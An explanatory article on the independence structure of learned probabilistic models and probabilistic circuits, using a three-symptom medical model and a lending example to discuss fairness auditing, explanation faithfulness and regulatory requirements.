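# Explaining the Independence Structure of Learned Probabilistic Models

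## Learned probabilistic models and statistical independence

A learned probabilistic model is fitted to data and assigns a probability to every possible combination of values of its variables. For example, a model fitted to a hospital's records of symptoms assigns a probability to "fever and cough but no fatigue". The probabilities of all the combinations add up to one, and statisticians call the whole assignment a joint distribution. The model's independence structure is the set of facts about which variables carry no information about which others, and under what conditions. A structural explanation presents those facts in a form that a person can read, such as a graph, a tree or a list of rules.

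A small example, the three-symptom model, is enough to show most of the ideas. A clinic sees two equally common types of patient, but nobody observes a patient's type. Fever, cough and fatigue each occur with probability 0.9 in the first type and 0.1 in the second. Within each type the symptoms are independent, so their probabilities multiply. A patient of the first type has all three symptoms with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and a patient of the second type with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The probability for a randomly chosen patient is the average of the two, 0.365. The other entries in the joint table are calculated the same way.

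| Symptoms present | Number of such patterns | Each pattern, first type | Each pattern, second type | Each pattern, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 0.729 | 0.001 | 0.365 |
| Exactly two | 3 | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.045 |
| Exactly one | 3 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.045 |
| None | 1 | 0.001 | 0.729 | 0.365 |

In practice, a learning algorithm has to estimate the 0.9 and the 0.1 from data. It starts from a family of distributions with adjustable parameters and looks for the parameter values that make the recorded data as probable as possible (maximum likelihood). Hidden variables such as the patient type make this harder. The usual solution is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between computing how probable each type is for each patient under the current parameters and re-estimating the parameters with those probabilities as weights. An independence in the learned model is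 a property of the model and may not hold among the patients, because the model may describe them badly.

The joint distribution can be queried with two operations, marginalising and conditioning, which Peharz (2026) explains at length in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*. Marginalising means summing over the variables one wants to ignore. The probability that cough and fatigue occur together, whatever the temperature, is 0.365 + 0.045 = 0.41, the sum of the probabilities with and without fever. Conditioning means fixing the observed variables and rescaling the probabilities. Half of all patients cough, so the probability of fatigue given a cough is 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. Peharz gives the example of a doctor who estimates cerebral blood flow from 20 EEG channels, two of which have dropped out. With a full joint distribution, the doctor can sum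 out the two missing channels and condition on the other 18 without a new model.

A table of joint probabilities for three yes-or-no symptoms has eight rows, and one for thirty symptoms has more than a billion. Any model of realistic size therefore has to store its distribution in compressed form, and independence is the main property that makes this possible.

### Independence, with and without conditions

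Two variables X and Y are independent when P(x, y) = P(x) P(y) for all their values, or equivalently when learning the value of Y does not change the probabilities of X. If half of a model's patients have a fever and one in ten is left-handed, independence requires that exactly 5% of patients are left-handed and have a fever. In the three-symptom model, cough and fatigue are far from independent. Each has probability 0.5, so if they were independent they would occur together with probability 0.25, but the model gives 0.41.

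Two variables x and y are conditionally independent given a third variable z if P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z) for every value of z. Cough and fatigue are conditionally independent given the patient type, since they occur together with probability 0.81 = 0.9 × 0.9 in the first type and 0.01 = 0.1 × 0.1 in the second. They are not conditionally independent given fever, since 73% of feverish patients have both, whereas independence would give 0.82 × 0.82, or about 67%. The three-symptom model therefore contains an independence given the patient type, which is unobserved, but none among the three observed symptoms alone.

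Conditioning can also create dependence, as when two independent causes become dependent once their common effect is observed. Peharz describes a doctoral student whose experiments fail, either because the theory is wrong or because the code has a bug. If each problem independently has a probability of 0.1 and either is enough to cause failure, the probability of a bug given a failure is 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53. If the student then learns that the theory is wrong, the probability of a bug falls back to 0.1.

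*Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 2013; first appeared in 1996) formalised a weaker relation than conditional independence. Under context-specific independence, two variables are independent given one particular value of the conditioning variable but may be dependent given its other values. For example, a drug might cause a rash in 60% of allergic patients and 5% of the rest, while 2% of patients who do not take it develop a rash, whether or not they are allergic. Rash and allergy are then independent among patients who do not take the drug but dependent among those who do. The statement "rash is conditionally independent of allergy given drug status" is therefore false, and a list containing only statements of that form would omit the useful fact that the two are independent in patients who do not take the drug.

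### Measuring dependence in bits

The parameters of a learned model come out of an optimiser with many decimal places, and the equations above will rarely hold exactly. It helps to have a measure of how far they fail. Information theory takes the information in an event to be the negative logarithm of its probability, and from this one builds the mutual information of two variables:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ],

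where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is the average number of bits that knowing one variable saves in describing the other, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. For cough and fatigue it comes to 0.32 bits, out of a possible 1.

Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), applies the same formula within each value of Z and averages the results, weighted by how common each value is. It is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. Cough and fatigue still share 0.09 bits given fever, but none given the patient type.

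Conditional mutual information is an average over contexts, so it can almost hide a dependence confined to a rare context, which may well be the one a doctor cares about. Suppose that half of all patients are allergic and that one in a hundred, chosen without regard to allergy, takes the drug from the earlier example. Among those who take it, the mutual information between allergy and rash is 0.28 bits. The conditional mutual information over all patients is below 0.003 bits, which looks like independence.

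### Bayesian networks and Markov networks

Graphs are the oldest way to write down independences. In a Bayesian network, each variable is a node, the arrows between nodes never form a directed cycle, and each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Each node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values, and multiplying the tables gives the joint distribution. In the three-symptom model, the type is a node with an arrow to each symptom. This network needs seven numbers (one for the type and two for each symptom), while a full table over the four yes-or-no variables would need fifteen.

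A procedure called d-separation finds further independences in the graph by checking every path between two variables. A known variable blocks a path that passes through it, unless it is a common effect, where two arrows on the path meet. A common effect blocks the path as long as neither it nor anything downstream of it is known. If every path is blocked, the two variables are independent given the known variables. The student's bug and flawed theory follow this rule.

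Markov networks join variables with plain lines instead of arrows. The joint distribution is a product of non-negative scores on linked groups of variables, divided by a constant so that it sums to one. Two variables are independent given a third set whenever that set cuts every path between them. This is simpler to read, but the graph can't show some independence patterns. For example, a Markov network needs a line between the bug and the flawed theory because the two are dependent once the failure is known, so it can't show that they are independent before then.

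Neither kind of graph, on its own, can express an independence that holds only for some values of a variable. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a variable X with three binary parents, U, V and W, where V and W have no influence on X when U is true. The ordinary probability table for X has eight rows, but at most five of them are distinct. They store the table as a decision tree instead. In a given context, a parent that appears on no compatible branch has no influence on X, so one deletes its arrow to X and runs d-separation on the remaining graph. The check on the tree is sound, meaning that every independence it finds is real. It is not complete, because it uses only the shape of the tree and so misses independences that arise when separate leaves happen to hold equal probabilities.

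Desana and Schnörr (2017), in *Sum-Product Graphical Models*, describe a distribution in which the value of one variable, Z, determines how the others depend on one another. When Z is 0, the variables B, C and D are independent of one another given A. When Z is 1, the same variables form a chain from A to B to C to D. Each pattern is easy to draw as a graph on its own, but a standard graph of the whole distribution has to put all five variables into a single factor, which loses both patterns.

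A second drawback of graphs is that marginalising in a Bayesian or Markov network is NP-hard in general. No known method does it quickly in every case, and exact marginalisation is practical mainly when the graph is close to a tree.

### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit stores the calculation of a probability as a network. In Peharz's definition, the network has three kinds of node. The leaves are simple distributions, often over one variable each. A product node multiplies its inputs, and a sum node takes a weighted sum of them. The weights can be any non-negative numbers, but one can always rescale them to add up to one without changing the distribution. The final node, or root, returns the probability of the whole combination of values. Sum-product networks, which París, Sánchez-Cauce and Díez (2020) survey in *Sum-product networks*, are one family of such circuits. "Probabilistic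 circuit" is a newer umbrella term for several closely related designs.

The three-symptom model can be written as a circuit of nine nodes. The root is a sum node with weights 0.5 and 0.5, and its children are two product nodes, one for each patient type. Each product node has three leaves, for fever, cough and fatigue. Every leaf gives its symptom probability 0.9 under the first product node and 0.1 under the second. To evaluate a pattern, each product node multiplies the values from its three leaves, and the root averages the two products.

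Such a circuit is more than a compact formula when its nodes meet two conditions on their scope. A node's scope is the set of variables that its calculation involves.

- Decomposability: the inputs of a product node have no variables in common. A product of two leaves that both describe cough, each with probability 0.9, would give 0.81 for "cough" and 0.01 for "no cough", which do not add up to one.
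- Smoothness: the inputs of a sum node all have the same scope. París and colleagues call this completeness. It is the less demanding condition, since one can usually repair a circuit that lacks it.

With both in place, marginals are exact. Marginalising means summing over all values of a variable, and this sum can move down through the circuit. At a sum node, the marginal of a weighted average is the weighted average of the marginals. At a product node, the variable belongs to only one of the inputs, so the sum passes into that input and leaves the others unchanged. At the leaves, summing a distribution over all its values gives 1. To marginalise fever out of the three-symptom circuit, one replaces both fever leaves with 1 and evaluates as usual: 0.5 × (1 × 0.9 × 0.9) + 0.5 × (1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.41. This requires a single pass, which takes time proportional to the number of connections in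 the circuit. Conditioning is nearly as easy. If the patient has a fever, the weights at the root shift from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability of a cough becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A product node multiplies its children's distributions, which makes their variables independent within the node but generally not in the model as a whole. Peharz stresses that a mixture of factorised distributions does not usually factorise. For example, a weighted sum of Gaussians can approximate any density, even if all variables are independent within each Gaussian. In the three-symptom circuit, cough and fatigue are independent within both product nodes but have 0.32 bits of mutual information in the full distribution.

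The product nodes show independence given a hidden choice. Peharz, Gens and colleagues (2016), in *On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks*, treat each sum node as an unobserved variable that has been summed out, with one value for each branch. Here that variable is the patient type. A circuit learned from real data may have thousands of these variables, none of them named, and the reader has to work out what each one stands for. Desana and Schnörr complain that translating a graphical model into a circuit hides a factorisation that was easy to see in the original model, and París and colleagues also find independences easier to read in a graph. One response is the ExSPN algorithm, which converts a sum-product network into a tree of contexts.

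### How LearnSPN builds a circuit

A person or an algorithm must choose which nodes a circuit contains. *Learning the Structure of Sum-Product Networks* (Gens and Domingos, 2013) introduced the classic method, LearnSPN. It works on a data table with one row per patient and one column per variable. If the table has a single column, LearnSPN fits a leaf. Otherwise it tests the columns for independence. If they fall into groups that seem unrelated, it creates a product node and repeats the procedure on each group. If not, it sorts the rows into clusters of similar patients, creates a sum node whose weights are the clusters' shares of the rows, and repeats the procedure on each cluster.

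In a sample of 1,000 patients with exactly the proportions of the three-symptom table, cough and fatigue occur together in 410 patients, whereas independence would give 250. LearnSPN therefore cannot split the columns and clusters the rows instead. A sensible clustering separates the 500 patients with two or three symptoms from the 500 with one or none. In the first cluster, 82% have both cough and fatigue, compared with 0.91 × 0.91, or 82.8%, under independence. A chi-squared test of this difference gives a value of about 4.9. At a 1% significance level, the test does not reject independence, and LearnSPN learns the right structure with slightly wrong leaves (0.91 and 0.09 instead of 0.9 and 0.1). At a 5% level, the test rejects independence, and LearnSPN goes on to split patients who need no further splitting.

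The independences in a learned circuit therefore depend partly on a threshold that somebody chose. *Bayesian Learning of Sum-Product Networks* (2019) describes most structure learning for these networks, including LearnSPN, as heuristic. In *SymCircuit*, Ju (2026) objects that such greedy methods can never undo an early mistake and don't indicate how uncertain the structure is. Ju instead trained a Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, to propose whole circuits. On NLTCS, a small standard dataset, this closed 93% of the gap to LearnSPN, so LearnSPN was still slightly ahead.

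### Circuits and language models

Circuits have grown much larger but still trail the neural networks that most people use. In *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) replaced the dense weight tables inside sum nodes with sparse, structured ones, which let them expand a text model from about 33,000 hidden states to about 524,000. On Text8, a benchmark of English text, their circuit needed 1.57 bits per character, compared with 1.69 for the dense version and at most 1.47 for SEDD, a diffusion model. The gap is wider on the One Billion Word benchmark, which has a vocabulary of 8,192 word pieces. The circuit's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options at each step) was 190, down from 321, while SEDD's was at most 40.

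Part of the reason is the circuit's fixed structure. In *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built two artificial datasets, one where each dependence links neighbouring positions and one where it links distant positions. They trained the same circuit on both, changing only the order of its leaves. The circuit's loss per token was about 3.15 when the order matched the data, close to the Transformer's 3.02, and about 6.3 when it did not. A Transformer's attention mechanism determines from the input which positions influence which, so this structure does not have to be fixed in advance. Zhao and colleagues also prove that circuits that can mix several splitting patterns are strictly more expressive, but mixing patterns brought almost no gain on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of real text. There is not yet a good way to train such circuits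 at scale.

An autoregressive language model also defines a joint distribution. It predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it, and the product of the predicted probabilities is the probability of the whole text, by the chain rule, which holds for any distribution. Peharz points out that such a model amounts to a fully connected Bayesian network, in which every variable has an arrow from every earlier one, so there are no missing arrows to indicate independences. Some independences may well hold in the learned distribution, perhaps only after certain opening tokens, but the model's structure does not show them, and marginalising to look for them is hard.

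The three-symptom model can also take this form. Fever has probability 0.5. Cough has probability 0.82 after fever and 0.18 otherwise. Fatigue has probability 0.89 if both other symptoms are present, 0.5 if only one is, and 0.11 if neither is. Multiplying these probabilities reproduces the joint table exactly, apart from rounding, without using the two types of patient.

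## What an auditor can learn from a model's independence structure

An auditor examines a model on behalf of people who did not build it, such as a regulator, a hospital board or a bank's compliance department. The argument for giving auditors a list of the model's independences has three premises. First, one independence statement answers many questions at once. Second, someone who knows the field can judge, without reading the parameters, whether the statement describes acceptable behaviour. Third, if the statement is true of the model, the auditor learns something that a handful of test cases would not show. All three premises need qualifying, and a lending example illustrates most of the qualifications.

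### A lending example

Suppose a bank fits a model to its loan applications. Half of the applicants belong to group one and half to group two. The bank's records mark one postcode area, where 80% of group one and 20% of group two live. The model approves 30% of applicants from the marked postcode and 70% of all others, whatever their group. Approval is therefore conditionally independent of group given postcode. The approval rates of the two groups still differ:

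- Group one: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38
- Group two: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62

The decision uses postcode, not group, but postcode carries enough information about group to produce the gap. A Stanford course text, *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, describes the "folk theory" of fair machine learning as the belief that a model can't discriminate on race if race isn't one of its inputs.

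Several standard fairness criteria are independence claims. To state them, we need to add one more variable to the example, whether the applicant would repay. Suppose 80% of applicants would repay in each group and postcode, regardless of the bank's decision.

| Criterion | Independence claim | In the lending model |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval is independent of group | Fails: 0.38 against 0.62 |
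| Parity within postcodes | Approval is independent of group given postcode | Holds: 0.3 or 0.7 in both groups |
| Equalised odds | Approval is independent of group given repayment | Fails: 38% of good payers in group one get a loan, 62% in group two |
| Sufficiency | Repayment is independent of group given approval | Holds: 80% of approved applicants repay in both groups |

The auditor has to choose among these criteria, and often no model can meet them all. Demographic parity requires approval to be independent of group, and sufficiency requires repayment to be independent of group given approval. Together they imply that repayment is independent of group, so no model can satisfy both when the groups repay at different rates.

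*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that group fairness criteria usually refer to a distribution of people, not a fixed test set, so verifying them requires reasoning about conditional probabilities. A learned probabilistic model supplies such a distribution. In *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)*, Ceragioli and Primiero (2025) address a related criterion, individual fairness, with a logical calculus whose rules check for conditional independence between protected and target variables.

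### How many questions one statement answers

Approval can be independent of group given postcode even when the model treats the groups very differently at each level of income. Suppose the bank also records income, and half of each group has a high income in each postcode. In the marked postcode, the model approves 50% of high earners and 10% of low earners from group one, but 10% of high earners and 50% of low earners from group two. Both groups have an approval rate of 30% there, so the independence still holds.

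The auditor needs the stronger statement that, given postcode, approval is independent of group and all the other recorded variables taken together. Once an applicant's postcode is known, no combination of other recorded facts changes the model's probability of approval. With ten other variables, each recorded as yes, no or unknown, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 partial descriptions of an applicant in each postcode area, so this one statement covers 118,098 comparisons between the groups across the two areas. It does not cover applicants whose postcode is unknown, for whom learning that they belong to group one lowers the probability of approval from 0.5 to 0.38.

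Partial descriptions matter because a Bayesian network classifier in effect contains a separate classifier for every subset of the features, as Choi, Farnadi and colleagues point out in *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns* (2019). They define a discrimination pattern as a case where disclosing a sensitive attribute changes the probability of a favourable decision by more than a threshold δ:

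|P(d | x, y) − P(d | y)| > δ,

where d is the favourable decision, x the sensitive information and y whatever else the model knows about the person. At a threshold of 0.1, the lending model has a pattern when it knows nothing else about the applicant (the change is 0.12) and none when it knows the postcode (the change is 0).

The paper's small example sets a threshold of 0.2 for how much disclosing the sensitive attribute may change the prediction. Disclosing it alone changes the prediction by at most 0.109, and disclosing it when the model knows everything else changes the prediction by at most 0.167, so both checks pass. But when one of the two non-sensitive features is missing, disclosing the sensitive attribute can change the prediction by as much as 0.225, which exceeds the threshold.

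### What spot checks miss

The number of possible patterns grows very fast with the number of features. Choi, Farnadi and colleagues count about 15,000 for COMPAS, a reoffending dataset with seven features, and about 23 billion for a German credit dataset with twenty. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of those 23 billion by hand.

*Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits* (Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi, 2022) extended the search for patterns from naive Bayes models, in which all features are independent given the decision, to probabilistic circuits. The algorithm adds one piece of information about a person at a time. At each step it computes the change that disclosure makes and an upper bound on the change for every longer description that extends the current one. If the bound is below the threshold, it skips them. If the algorithm finishes without finding a pattern, the model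 has none. On COMPAS, the search for the worst pattern took 24.4 seconds, compared with 40.2 seconds for trying every combination.

They also tested models that already looked fair, by training circuits on COMPAS data after applying an algorithm that removes discrimination from the records. In one of these circuits, the groups' rates of favourable predictions differed by only 0.014 and the violation of equalised odds was zero to three decimal places. It still had 894 discrimination patterns with a change above 0.05, compared with 3,866 in the circuit trained on the original data.

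A faster version of the method samples descriptions at random, favouring those with large changes. It quickly finds bad patterns but, like spot checks, can't establish that there are none.

Checks on past decisions also suffer from sampling noise. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 loan files and wants to compare approval rates between two groups within a subset that makes up 1% of applicants. That leaves about 50 files per group. If the true approval rate is 30% in both, chance alone produces a gap with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so the auditor could not reliably distinguish a real gap of 5 points from chance. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, finds that standard fairness metrics often raise false alarms in small groups and, because their thresholds are rigid, miss real disparities in large ones. If the model is a smooth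 and decomposable circuit, the auditor can compute the model's own probabilities exactly, with no sampling noise.

An auditor may not need a structural explanation. A pattern search answers the fairness question directly, and its results can be reasonably easy to read. In one COMPAS model, a single pattern about unmarried people under low to medium supervision represented 512 of the 1,164 patterns above 0.1. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) argues that auditors can check fairness across several groups without modelling the joint distribution across them. Ferrara's CONDOR method tests a conditional independence on rankings from a black-box system. It removes what the legitimate features explain from both the ranking and the protected attribute, then measures the remaining association between the two.

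If the auditor already knows which property to check, these methods may well be enough. A structural explanation is more useful when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. An auditor might not think to test whether a lending model ignores income, but an explanation showing that approval depends only on postcode would reveal it.

An auditor may also want to require less than exact independence. Choi, Farnadi and colleagues compared three naive Bayes models of COMPAS by log-likelihood, where higher means a better fit. The unconstrained model scored −207,055. Ruling out patterns above 0.1 lowered the score to −207,395, and making the sensitive attributes fully independent of the decision lowered it to −208,639, a drop more than four times as large.

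### Can an expert judge the statement?

A loan officer can easily judge the claim that only postcode affects approval, and would probably object to it. Many independence statements are harder to judge. In their survey *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language* (2020), Hennessy, Bugarín and Reiter warn that users may find it unintuitive that new evidence can make two variables dependent or independent. They also cite an older medical study in which respondents struggled with questions about conditional probability.

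An auditor can understand the statement correctly and still not know whether postcode is a fair reason to refuse a loan. Postcode might affect approval because of local house prices or because the bank avoided the area for decades, and either explanation could be consistent with the same joint distribution. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that statistical methods may be enough to enforce one goal, such as independence between a sensitive attribute and an outcome on a fixed dataset, but argue that pursuing several goals at once requires causal knowledge. Choi, Farnadi and colleagues likewise let domain experts decide which discrimination patterns to eliminate.

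Explanations can also make people more confident without giving them a reason to be. In a small trial described by Hennessy and colleagues, explanations from a medical Bayesian network affected clinicians' assessments but had no demonstrable effect on their trust. Even a large effect would not have shown that the trust was warranted. An explanation can justify trust only if it depends on how the model works. Suppose someone changes the lending model so that, in the marked postcode, it approves 20% of group one and 70% of group two. If an explanation method still reports that group makes no difference once the postcode is known, then its report on the original model happened to be correct but gave the auditor no reason to trust that model.

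### A true statement about a bad model

An explanation can be true of the model but misleading about the people the model describes. *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck, 2020) gives an example of a classifier with one sensitive attribute and one other feature. The classifier gives the following probabilities of a favourable decision.

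| | Feature present | Feature absent | Share with the feature in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 0.8 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Group two | 0.7 | 0.4 | 40% |

In the data, the average is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65 for group one and 0.52 for group two. Suppose the auditor uses a poor model of the population, in which half of each group has the feature. Both averages are then 0.55, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the classifier satisfies demographic parity, because the independence holds only in the model. An audit therefore has to test both how well the model fits the population and whether the explanation fits the model.

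An independence can depend on a circuit's weights and not on its shape. In the same paper, for example, Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck wanted a model in which a hidden "fair decision" is independent of the sensitive attribute. Their circuit has four branches, one for each combination of their values. Arbitrary branch weights can make the decision and the attribute dependent, so they forced each weight to be the product of a probability for the attribute and a probability for the decision.

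A circuit for the lending model could likewise have one branch for each combination of group and postcode, with weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. If group and postcode were independent, all four would be 0.25. A drawing of the circuit without its weights would look the same in both cases, so an auditor who saw only the drawing couldn't tell whether postcode helps predict group.

### Four kinds of explanation

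A structural explanation describes the whole model, but many people who ask for an explanation want to know about one case. Lacave and Díez (2002) divided explanations of Bayesian networks into those of the model, the reasoning and the evidence. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) added explanations of decisions. A broker who uses the lending model to advise clients might want any of these four kinds.

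- Explanation of the model: group is related to approval only through postcode. This is a structural explanation.
- Explanation of the reasoning: the broker learns that a client belongs to group one. This raises the probability of the marked postcode from 0.5 to 0.8, which lowers the probability of approval from 0.5 to 0.38.
- Explanation of the evidence: the bank has refused an applicant. The most probable account is that the applicant belongs to group one and lives in the marked postcode, which has a probability of 0.28 / 0.5 = 0.56 given the refusal.
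- Explanation of a decision: the broker tells clients to apply only if approval is more likely than not, and so advises a client from group one against it. Should the broker first ask for the postcode? There is an 80% chance that the answer would leave the advice unchanged. Derks and de Waal call this the same-decision probability.

Derks and de Waal leave explanation of the model out of their taxonomy because they want to help users understand how and why a model made its predictions. Hennessy and colleagues similarly think a doctor would not be interested in the intricacies of a network, but that a description of the model could help developers build and debug it. The auditor's needs are closer to the developer's. An auditor who reads only explanations of individual cases can see that postcode mattered in each one without learning that it is the only path from group to approval.

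### What courts and regulators ask for

European law mostly requires explanations of individual decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

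The judgment, as quoted by the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, requires a company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The word "actually" appears to exclude a plausible story about how such systems usually work. According to *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (MLex, 2025), a company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must inform an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

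The EU AI Act adds two requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which include credit scoring. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough that the organisations using it can interpret its output. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

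The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four voluntary principles of explainable AI in 2021. Under one of them, explanation accuracy, an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the process that led to it.

None of these texts mentions independence structure. An accurate list of independences could help a bank meet their requirements, for example by supporting a statement that an applicant's group had no effect beyond the effect of the postcode. But the list would not be enough for a refused customer, who also needs to know which of her own details counted against her.

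### Rudin's objection

Some critics think it is a mistake to try to explain complicated models. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known version of this case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), where she recommends building models that people can understand directly. She argues that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original, and that any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, without the user knowing which. She also disputes that interpretable models are generally less accurate. On data with meaningful features, such as criminal records, she finds that a short list of rules can often match a complicated model's accuracy.

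Her dilemma applies much less to independence statements than to the simplified copies of a model that she mainly has in mind. A copy has to predict the model's output for every input, so it makes errors wherever it simplifies. The statement "approval is independent of group given postcode" is true of the lending model, but it doesn't specify the approval rates, so it would still be true if they were 0.2 and 0.9 instead of 0.3 and 0.7. A structural explanation can therefore be much smaller than the model without containing anything false.

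Switching to interpretable models wouldn't remove the need for explanations either. Bayesian networks are a standard example of a transparent model, yet Hennessy and colleagues find them hard to interpret in their raw form, and a doctoral thesis, *Explainable Bayesian networks* (2024), argues that they would benefit from explanation. An outside auditor also rarely chooses the model. Still, Rudin's advice is sound for a bank that hasn't built a model yet. If a small, readable model fits the applicant data as well as a circuit with thousands of hidden components, the bank has little reason to use the circuit.

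### Proposals to base AI safety on inspectable models

Two proposals would give probabilistic models a much larger role, as a safeguard for very capable AI systems. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Such a system could estimate how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk were too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

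*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components: a model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that an AI system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it won't. People would need to inspect the world model, and its independences would be a natural thing to examine. Both proposals are still research programmes, and neither depends on existing methods for explaining independence structure.

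Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbolic models, and that our models of the physical world, including human bodies, are not detailed and accurate enough to support strong guarantees. The same problem arose in the example with the two averages of 0.55, where the calculation was correct but the model of the population was wrong.

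## What makes an explanation of independence structure faithful

An explanation can be right about one thing and wrong about another, so we need to know what it describes before we can judge it. For example, a report that cough and fatigue are connected in the three-symptom model could describe any of four things.

| What the claim describes | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The world's causal structure | The same infection causes both symptoms | Experiments or medical knowledge |
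| The data | 410 of 1,000 recorded patients have both symptoms | Count the records |
| The learned distribution | A cough raises the probability of fatigue from 0.5 to 0.82 | Calculate it from the model |
| The machinery | The circuit's root is a sum node with two branches | Inspect the circuit |

Different causal structures can produce the same joint distribution, so no calculation on that distribution can identify the right one. In the lending model, for example, different reasons why postcode affects approval can produce the same distribution.

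The data and the learned distribution also differ, even when the model is good. Suppose someone tosses two coins together 101 times. The two columns of results would be exactly independent only if 101 times the number of double heads equalled the product of the two coins' head counts. Because 101 is prime, this can't happen unless one of the coins lands the same way every time. A model fitted to the tosses may still treat the coins as independent, and would probably be correct.

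In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) compared how well an explanation matches a model with how well it matches the data. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula accounted for 92% of the variation in the predictions but only 67% of the variation in the actual costs, compared with 78% for a linear formula fitted directly to the costs and 87% for the network itself.

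In a second experiment, on Californian house prices, the network trained only on homes in the middle 80% of the income range. A linear formula matched the network about equally well in that range and in the richest tenth, which the training data excluded. The formula predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle range but more accurately in the richest tenth, a difference that could not be detected from how closely the formula matched the network.

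For an audit, a structural explanation should normally describe the learned distribution, because that distribution determines every probability the model can give, regardless of what caused the data or how the software does the arithmetic.

### One distribution, many circuits

Circuits with different structures can compute the same distribution, which is easy to miss because a circuit already looks like an explanation. For example, one circuit for two independent fair coins has a single product node with two leaves, each of which gives heads a probability of 0.5. Another has a sum node over four product nodes, one for each outcome (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails), each with a weight of 0.25. Both circuits give each outcome a probability of 0.25.

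Someone reading the four-branch circuit might report a hidden variable with four values that determines both coins. This describes the nodes accurately but is misleading about the distribution, because the coins are independent.

Infinitely many circuits represent the same two coins. For example, a sum node could have two equally weighted branches, with the second coin fair in both and the first coin showing heads with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. Any two probabilities that average 0.5 would also work.

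Mixing branches that each contain strong dependence can produce independence. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) gives an example with continuous variables that works equally well with two coins. The coins always match in one branch and always differ in the other. An equal mixture of the two branches again gives each outcome a probability of 0.25, so the coins are independent. The three-symptom circuit is the reverse case, with independence inside each branch and dependence in the mixture. A reader therefore can't infer that a mixture is independent, or dependent, because its branches are.

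LearnSPN at least places its product nodes where some columns of the data looked unrelated. *Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks* (Peharz, Trapp and colleagues, 2018) uses circuits called RAT-SPNs, whose layout is generated at random before training, without using the data. The algorithm randomly splits the variables into two halves, splits each half again down to a chosen depth, and repeats the whole procedure several times. It gives each group of variables several nodes and multiplies every node of one half with every node of the other. Training then adjusts only the weights and the leaves.

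Suppose such a circuit covers thirty symptoms, with one level of splitting, ten distributions for each half and twenty repetitions. Each repetition produces 10 × 10 = 100 product nodes, and the root is a weighted sum of all 2,000. Some of those product nodes separate fever from cough only because the two happened to land in different halves. The weights at the root can restore the dependence between them.

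In *Random Sum-Product Networks*, Peharz, Vergari and colleagues (2019) tested circuits with random layouts on twenty standard datasets. These circuits had a higher average test log-likelihood than LearnSPN on twelve of the datasets, though many of the differences were small. The layout clearly mattered on some datasets. On one of DNA sequences, the random circuit scored −97.2 and LearnSPN scored −82.5. But if a circuit with a random layout can often fit about as well as one with a learned layout, a good fit is weak evidence that a circuit's layout describes anything in the data.

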